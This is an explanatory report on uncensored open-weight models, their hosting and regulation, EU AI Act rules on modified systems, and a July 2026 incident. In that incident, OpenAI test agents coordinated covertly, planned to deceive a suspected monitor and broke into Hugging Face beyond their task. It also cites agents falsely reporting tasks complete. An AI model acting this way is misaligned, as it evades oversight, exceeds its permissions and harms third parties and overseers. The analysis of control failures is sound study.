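In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. Testers made each request once and did not argue with refusals, so a persistent user might have got more help.

The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. They complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher. Many ordinary safeguards were evidently weak before anyone had altered them.

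Two of the 27 models were altered versions that anyone could download. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model gave about the same number of answers, each figure rests on roughly 90 answers, enough to show that these two models refused few requests. The results can't be used to describe thousands of others, particularly because Tech Against Terrorism chose these two as a worst case.

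*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested a broader sample, putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models from the main model families and to five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the pilot, which used different requests, but they show that an altered model can still refuse some requests. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

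Results like these depend on who grades the answers. For the 2025 study, the author graded 300 answers by hand and tested five AI models against those grades. The models matched the author's grades on whether an answer complied in 68.3 to 99.7 per cent of cases. The study used the best of them, GPT-5, but a careless choice could have changed the results considerably. The comparison also relied on one person's judgement.

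More fundamentally, compliance measures willingness, so a model that willingly gives wrong instructions counts as compliant. The altered models' compliance rates of 89 and 100 per cent therefore do not show how much of their output was correct. For this reason, Tech Against Terrorism also judged whether answers gave more help than a competent person could find by searching the web. Across all the models, about a third did.

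Altering a model can make it less capable. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges measurable losses in some altered models and says the outcome is uncertain for the largest ones. The 2025 study cites earlier work that found little loss on general tests. Both can be true because the damage probably depends on the model and on how carefully somebody altered it. A somewhat weaker model may still be good enough for a particular crime.

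Researchers need to test whether an altered copy of a model agrees to harmful requests and how well that same copy can carry them out. Anthropic has results on both questions for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, though apparently not for the same version. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, after alteration, agreed to every harmful request in the test. It would be useful to know whether the altered version was still as good at writing exploits.

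### From the hosting site to the user

A hosting site can no longer track a file once somebody downloads it, but a company that runs the model for customers can still monitor and block those customers. Few companies ran altered models for customers in October 2025. The 2025 study found only one altered model among 529 models on OpenRouter.

A start-up in Palo Alto has begun selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers can use it through a web browser. SC Media reports that customers can add their own filters and that the company is working to prevent violent uses but does not yet have robust identity checks. A co-founder says defenders need such a model to imitate attackers.

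A service like this makes large altered models available to people who can't afford the hardware to run them. The company running it can also keep records and block customers, and a government can regulate that company. Whether this is better than private copies depends largely on whether the company checks who its customers are.

Someone who wants to run a large altered model privately usually has to rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider knows who is paying and can close the account, but it doesn't normally inspect its customers' programs, and many customers would leave if it did. In 2024 US officials proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models capable of serious cyberattacks. The rules never took effect, and they applied to training a model rather than running a finished one, which takes far less computing power. Tech Against Terrorism more modestly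 proposes that companies running models for others check customers who use altered ones on a large scale.

Once a user has the file for a small model, they can run it without any of these companies. The most common size in the 2025 study was about 8 billion weights, which fits on a good home computer. The user alone then decides what the model does, and the police will probably learn of a crime only after it has happened.

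### The model that Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The site can remove the content or suspend the account. ConductAtlas notes that the site can also act case by case on material outside the listed categories. The prohibitions concern what a model is designed to do, so a model that simply never refuses requests doesn't clearly break them.

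Reporting a model from its page opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Outsiders can then see the complaint and the uploader's reply, but the discussion may also alert people to a dangerous file they had not noticed.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had openly offered it for offensive cyber operations. 何, summarising Stokel-Walker's report, says the same uploader's other altered models stayed on the site, including one that was claimed to refuse only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other accounts offered a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 for cyberattacks and a GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader claimed to have tested on ransomware.

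Those last two seem to break the same rule as the model that Hugging Face took down. It is unclear whether the company had reviewed them and decided to keep them or had not looked at them. Either way, enforcing the rule against one upload but not similar ones gives little protection, because anyone looking for such a model can download another.

Removed models can also reappear elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, deleted at least 50,000 that produced likenesses of real people. Users reuploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

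Hugging Face had a much simpler case in November 2026, when it disabled five models that carried a Windows trojan, a hidden program that gives an attacker access to the user's computer. Some were offered as "uncensored" models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that people had downloaded them 2,428 times and that one copy remained available on another site. A researcher had found them by scanning every public repository. Scanning works for this because a model file has no legitimate reason to contain a trojan. But scanning an altered model's weights cannot show whether the next person to download it will use it for security testing or extortion.

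Still, removals could have a large effect on casual use. In the 2025 study, five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the tracked downloads, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8 per cent. Hugging Face could therefore review the altered models that most people use without examining millions of files. But WXXI News reports that the toolmaker behind the 13 million figure is already preparing to keep his software available if the big sites restrict altered models.

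### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The published file is not a promising chokepoint, because US export rules generally exclude technology that is already public.

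A US rule of January 2025 put the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control, but exempted models that their developers had "published". *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that this means making a model available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the general exclusion for published technology is older and does not depend on it. According to Just Security, controls on open models would probably not work anyway, because people would easily get round them.

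Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, Z.ai could not comply with a similar letter from officials about GLM-5.3. Lawfare points out that Z.ai released the earlier GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable order, under a licence that lets anyone download and run it.

Governments can still act before a developer publishes a model's weights. The United States could in principle require an American developer to get a licence while the weights are secret, although such an order might face the same legal objections as the one against Fable 5. It can also restrict the chips and other American goods that a foreign developer needs for its next model. Neither step affects copies that people already have.

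The US government can also regulate American companies that host or run models. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make these companies liable for hosting Chinese models, along with trade restrictions on Moonshot AI.

Liability for hosts would be the more direct of these two measures, since it could make the files harder to find. But it would be a poor way to target altered copies, because it would cover the many unaltered Chinese models and miss altered versions of American ones. In the 2025 study, 4,386 of the 8,608 repositories held versions of Llama, from the American company Meta. Foreign sites could continue to offer both the Chinese models and the altered American ones.

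### Bills in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives tried altered models in April 2026 at a closed briefing organised by the House Homeland Security Committee and a government-backed research centre. No bill specifically on altered models appears to have followed by late 2026, but several proposals would affect open models in other ways.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI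 Kill Switch’*). Hobbyists who alter models would fall well below these thresholds. A large company that published its weights might be covered, but it could not shut down copies on other people's computers. If read strictly, the bill could discourage such companies from publishing weights at all.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give the government power to block unsafe models. Officials could prevent altered copies by using that power before a developer published a model's weights, but using it afterwards would run into the same difficulty as export controls. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broader draft bill in the House would set up centres to test AI models for weaknesses and have the Government Accountability Office audit the protection of model weights and the security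 of open-source software.

None of these proposals deals directly with people who alter a model and upload it, though EU law puts some duties on those who modify models.

### Can a hosting rule separate research from misuse?

People have good reasons to alter a model. Researchers compare altered and original versions to learn how refusals work. Security teams need a model that will attack their own systems, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Safeguards also block legitimate work, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating the intrusion into its systems. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better Welsh may also weaken its refusals without knowing it.

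The toolmaker says that most demand for altered models comes from legitimate research, but he cannot see what people do with them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, says that releasing them freely is a clear risk but accepts that they help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Neither side can show that it is right without knowing how many people use the models for legitimate research and how many misuse them.

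A host could decide which models to remove based on the purpose that uploaders advertise, which appears to be why the GLM-5.3 version was removed. This takes little effort and removes open invitations to crime, but an uploader can easily evade it by changing the description and posting the same file again.

Testing how often a model refuses would be harder to evade, but it would also catch the wrong models. A security team and a criminal may use identical copies. Suppose Hugging Face banned any model that complied with more than half of a set of harmful requests. The average altered model in the 2025 study would easily fail. But the models in the pilot complied with an average of 42 per cent of requests when the user claimed to be a researcher, so some unaltered models could well fail too. The unaltered Kimi K3 attempted exploits for its testers.

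It makes more sense to judge an altered model by what somebody has added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that hosting sites limit access to models specifically trained for harmful purposes. A model trained to commit card fraud has far fewer innocent uses than one that merely answers every request. GitHub, a site for sharing code, makes a similar distinction, telling the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. Some cases are still hard to judge, such as a model trained on malware so that it can recognise it.

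For altered models with both good and bad uses, restricting access seems better than a ban. Some developers make people log in before downloading the original model. Third parties who post altered versions on Hugging Face don't have to do the same, so a user can avoid the login by choosing the version without safeguards. Hugging Face could require every altered copy to keep at least the original's access conditions, and ask users for their name and purpose if the model is good at something dangerous, such as writing exploits.

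An approved user could still pass the file on, and people can lie about their purpose. Researchers outside universities and companies might find it harder to get approval. But requiring approval would delay impulsive users and give investigators a record to start from, which they don't have when anyone can download the file anonymously.

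## When a changed system counts as a new one in EU law

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires companies to assess certain AI systems before putting them on the market. The results may no longer apply if somebody later retrains a system, connects it to new tools or uses it for something else. The Act therefore has to define when a changed system becomes a new one, and who must assess it again.

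The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. For some of the listed purposes, the provider can carry out this assessment itself. The provider must also monitor the system after the sale.

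### What makes a modification substantial

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines how the definition would work in practice. CERRE is a research organisation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

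A change counts only if it comes after the system goes on the market or into service, so retraining a prototype does not count. The Act is less clear about a provider trying out a new version on some of its users, as OpenAI did before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE warns that a strict reading would burden providers, while a loose one would weaken the Act.

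The change must also be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts systems that keep learning in use from a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly.

The provider can therefore assess a wide range of future changes at the start, which is more work, or assess a narrow range and risk having to repeat the assessment. But in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) considers it untenable to expect providers to anticipate every permissible change, particularly for systems that generate text and have no single clear use.

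Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider states in its documents. "Affect" is harder to interpret, because retraining might, for example, raise a system's average accuracy but lower it for one group of people. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. That seems to set a lower bar than the article, which requires an actual effect on compliance.

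The definition also leaves unclear whether several small changes can together count as a substantial one. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, included the phrase "a modification or a series of modifications", but the adopted text has only "a change". A provider might argue that none of its ten small updates was substantial. An authority could answer that the updated system should be compared with the one originally assessed, as the FDA does to guard against gradual decline. The authority would have the better argument, since otherwise a provider could avoid reassessment by dividing a large change into small ones.

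EU law treats a system as new after a substantial modification. But as CERRE points out, the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, lets makers reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect.

### Ordinary updates that are hard to classify

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. If the original assessment did not cover any of this, the changes are probably substantial.

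Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off changes no code or training data but could still alter who gets an interview. CERRE recommends that official guidance include examples of changes that do and do not count, and that it also cover changes to safeguards and human oversight. Including oversight makes sense because a system can become riskier when nobody is watching it, even if its software stays the same.

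The definition works least well when several systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner for those with a high risk rating. The first vendor retrains its system on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, which makes the ratings more accurate for elderly people.

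Suppose that the retrained system rates 15 per cent of patients as high-risk, down from 25 per cent. The alarm system will now react more slowly to some patients it would previously have monitored closely. Nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new ratings. The first vendor's update is probably not a substantial modification, but it has changed the care patients receive. CERRE asks who should be responsible for such effects, and the definition does not settle this because it applies to one system at a time.

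### A chatbot that becomes a recruiting tool

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and has to carry out the new assessment. The same applies to anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a company licenses a general chatbot and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. CERRE concludes that the company has become the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is one of the listed purposes. The company has not changed the chatbot's weights, and the chatbot's developer may not know that the tool exists.

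The company now has the same duties as any provider of a high-risk system. It must look for risks such as unfair treatment of some applicants, document the tool, test its accuracy and design it so that recruiters can oversee it. Then it must complete a conformity assessment. It will need information about the underlying model that only the developer has. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that suppliers further up the chain can have a duty to help.

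The company also has to deal with changes it did not make. If its tool calls the model through an alias, the developer can switch the alias to a newer model that ranks the same CVs differently. That may count as a substantial modification, depending partly on whether the company's assessment allowed for it. The safest course is to call a fixed snapshot and plan for when the developer retires it.

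The answer is less clear if the company simply gives the chatbot to all its staff as an assistant. Someone in personnel may use it to summarise CVs, and a colleague may ask it to compare the candidates' skills and degrees. The answers could influence who gets the job, even though nobody has built a recruiting tool. CERRE fears that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. The Act lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if the system performs only a preparatory task, although an authority can overrule that decision. Comparing candidates seems much closer to recruitment than summarising one CV, but even a summary can omit an applicant's best qualification.

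An AI agent with access to the company's files might start comparing candidates as one step in a broader task, without anyone asking it to. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case. The rule depends on identifying a person or company that changed the system's purpose, and here nobody decided to change it.

### A third of the original training

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules. Their providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

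The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when a modified model gets a new provider. If the original provider makes the change, the model legally remains the same. Its lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to it. On this reading, GPT-4o was one model before and after the sycophantic update. Kimi K3.1 Pro, though much better at hacking than K3, would also be the same model unless Moonshot did a new large training run. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the danger.

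Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" in the European Commission's guidelines is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure more firmly, as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines leave more room for exceptions and, as Nannini and colleagues note, do not bind the courts.

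A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six stands for roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights, this gives:

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
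| Fine-tuning on a small data set | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The number of weights is the same before and after, so it doesn't affect that ratio. Ordinary further training therefore crosses the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

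A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The 70-billion-weight model is below the systemic-risk line, so its fixed threshold is about 79 billion tokens. That is over 60 times lower than the relative threshold, so a modifier with less information faces a stricter rule. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens is still nearly 8,000 times too small to reach it.

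Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. UK AISI found that a few dozen examples can undo some of the defences built into a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens to attack its filtered models, which is still nearly 17,000 times fewer than 5 trillion. Under this criterion, someone who strips the refusals from an open model and uploads the result will almost never be a provider, but a company that trained the same model on 5 trillion more tokens of harmless text could become one.

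The Commission also chose this criterion because it did not think every modification should create a new provider, and it expected one this large to change a model significantly. Such a modification would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for the duties on copyright and training data. The Commission also argued that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so much extra training would change the systemic risk. It accepted that few modifications would meet the criterion at first and said it might revise its approach.

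These are good reasons not to demand paperwork from everyone who fine-tunes a model. They also imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards. That is fair to the provider of a hosted model, who controls what customers can change, but harder on the developer of an open-weight model. The Commission could still apply its broader standard and treat a modification that used little compute as a significant change in systemic risk. But the modifier would then take on the full duties for models with systemic risk, which most hobbyists could not come close to meeting. Modifiers who become providers of less capable models have lighter duties, which cover only the modification and its data.

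### Overseeing an agent that learns

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers need to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and intervene or stop it where appropriate. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article calls all of this "oversight", but Manheim and Homewood call the power to stop a system "control".

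An agent that learns in use makes each of these tasks harder. An overseer who understood the agent in January may not understand it in June, when its memory is full of new rules and it is using its tools in new combinations. Monitoring is difficult when the agent carries out many steps quickly. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which deployed agents reported a task as complete when it was not, so an overseer cannot rely on the agent's account. The overseer may also stop the agent too late, after it has sent an email or made a payment.

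Nannini and colleagues add that training may teach an agent to avoid supervision if its training text contains many examples of evasion, or if evading checks earned it a higher score in reinforcement learning. An instruction to cooperate is then not a dependable safeguard. They recommend limits outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises email should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. A person should have to approve any irreversible action with serious risks before the agent takes it. While waiting, the agent could continue with steps that do not depend on that action.

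Limits of this kind are the more reliable part of the proposal because they work even if the overseer has not noticed that the agent has changed. Approval depends on an overseer with the time and knowledge to refuse. An overseer who lacks either may become what one legal scholar calls a "liability sponge", a person blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

The definition of a substantial modification can also be hard to apply to these agents. Nannini and colleagues see no problem if an agent chooses among documented tools or looks up information, as long as the original assessment covered this. An agent that updates its weights from experience in ways the provider did not plan for may need a new assessment. They find it hardest to classify an agent whose behaviour drifts because of information stored from earlier sessions, or because it discovers new ways to combine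 its tools. In these cases, there may be no specific date on which anyone changed the agent.

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers regularly save a copy of an agent's memory, list of tools and rules. Providers would compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment and investigate if the difference passed a set limit. Without such records, a provider cannot distinguish a real change from the normal variation in an agent's answers. The researchers conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements. This follows from the duty to monitor compliance, since a provider cannot show that a system still complies without knowing how it has changed.

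### Disagreements about sameness

Ferrario examines the same rules philosophically, asking when an updated system is still the one that passed the assessment and when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The Act addresses the first question through the concept of substantial modification, but he finds no test for the second in the case of stand-alone systems.

His own test counts two systems as the same if they have the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same overall level of success in meeting them. A provider would combine measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into one score and divide the scores into bands. Fluctuations within a band would not matter, but a fall into a lower band would call for reassessment.

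Ferrario applies this test to software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the vendor retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers modify it too. Its accuracy stays stable and the vendor insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. The clinicians are right under Ferrario's test, unless the vendor had planned for such changes.

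A combined score has a serious weakness, because better security could hide worse results for elderly patients. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one measure could be tolerable if the others remain high. CERRE would instead let a significant change in bias or robustness be enough by itself to make a system count as new. That seems safer, because patients who receive worse care gain nothing from an improvement elsewhere.

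Ferrario's test for copies is more helpful for deciding whether good results at one hospital are evidence about another than for deciding the scope of a recall. In Ferrario's example, the vendor has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If one of them finds a fault, an authority must decide whether the other eleven have to act. Two identical files may perform differently because the patients differ, and the test could then treat them as different systems. For a recall, it would be better to compare the files themselves, for instance by their hashes.

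Ferrario and Hatherley consider the Act too coarse to prevent update opacity, because an update can change when a clinician should trust a system without making it a new system in law. They would use software engineers' existing monitoring tools to decide which changes to tell users about.

Both proposals assume that somebody can measure how well the system is working at any given time. Nannini and colleagues doubt this for agents, because methods for evaluating them are not yet mature. They also object that EU product law, from which the Act takes the idea of a substantial modification, was written for separate events such as a software patch. CERRE points out that a general chatbot has no original conformity assessment with which to compare a later version. Ferrario's approach therefore suits a system with one defined task, such as sorting patients, much better than it suits a chatbot or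 an agent with a growing memory.

### Duties in force and duties postponed

The rules on substantial modification have no practical force yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as the recruiting tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion about untraceable agents is better read as a warning about what providers will have to show when the duties begin, although in April they described it as the current legal position.

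The delay gives the Commission time to settle some of the doubtful cases. In June 2026 its AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on who is responsible when several companies contribute to a system.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. This later deadline applies to GPT-4o but not to Kimi K3. Publishing weights for download in the EU counts as putting a model on the market.

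The July amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and others that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack adequate safeguards. Users who bypass a lawful system's safeguards to make the images also break the law.

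If people find a way round the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. A provider that runs the system through its own website could be expected to track misuse there, whereas under the amendment, open-source releases may call for different measures.

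## Hundreds of agents at once: the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

The human oversight that the AI Act requires is much harder when hundreds of copies of a system work together. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and could stop them, but it did not find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

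### One model, many agents

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that lets the model use tools. The program sends the model a task. The model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a command, such as one to open a file. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text the model works from (its context), and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

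The weights don't change while the model runs, so a company can run thousands of agents on one model at once. Each agent, or instance, has its own task and context and normally has no contact with the others. But instances of one model tend to react similarly to the same situation, so they probably all share any fault found in one.

Four parts of a deployed agent can change:

| What changes | How it changes | How long the change lasts |
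|---|---|---|
| Context | The agent reads a file, a result or a message | Usually until the task ends |
| Stored notes | The agent saves information outside the model | Until someone deletes the notes |
| Skills and code | The agent saves a procedure or program for reuse | Until someone deletes it and whatever relies on it |
| Weights | The developer trains the model further, perhaps on the agents' own work | In every copy made from the new weights |

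All four kinds of change played a part in the intrusion.

### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of those 198 were probably impossible.

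The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it about what they found during six days at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help.

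Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned work to one another, shared programs and agreed on rules for changing shared files. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly assumed that OpenAI would have a second model read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They therefore set about trying to deceive this second model.

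Some agents went to Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. On 10 July one of them found login details that other people had left exposed online. From 11 to 13 July agents used such details, together with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data, to get deeper into its systems. They went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in, although agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

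The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to find solutions to the tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, because the agents could already calculate the flags.

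### Four warnings

OpenAI relied on a security monitoring tool and on-call staff to notice trouble. It also had AI systems that checked agents' chains of thought, but it had used them mainly on agents that helped its staff write code, not on research tests. The security tool and the staff did pick up warnings:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance of the messages had still not reached the leaders of incident response by early July |
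| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the store, which had stopped working the night before | They rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert led back to ExploitGym | They began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |

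Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several of these signs and failed to act on them. The 27 June decision is the hardest to defend, because staff knew what the agents were doing and could have stopped them. Manheim and Homewood class this kind of alert as a form of oversight that can prevent harm only if someone then uses a means of control. In early July the responders treated the problem as a fault in the software store. They repaired the fault and reported it to the store's developer, but the agents kept looking for other ways out.

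Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not whose, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in. The companies then realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

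The companies took so long to recognise that the agents were OpenAI's partly because each had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not see who was running the agents. OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed the attack, but did not connect them with the news. It later selected transcripts for the outside investigators partly by searching for Hugging Face's web address. The same search on 16 July would probably have revealed the connection.

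OpenAI's staff do not appear to have ended the attack knowingly. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

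### Twenty-nine weeks of reading

The agents produced the 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or some 580 an hour. At a minute each, one person would have needed about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks, to read them all. Ten people reading around the clock could have kept up on average. A company the size of OpenAI could afford that many readers, but it would have to know where to look.

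Reading the messages would not have been enough, because many were strings of abbreviations and task numbers that made little sense without the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read them all. That is about 65 years of full-time work, not including the time to find the relevant transcripts among those of tens of thousands of agents.

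The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Hugging Face also used AI for much of its investigation, using open-weight models after closed ones refused to help.

Relying on automated review means trusting the reviewing model's competence. Wijk and colleagues found that their reviewing model had missed a large amount of data for a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

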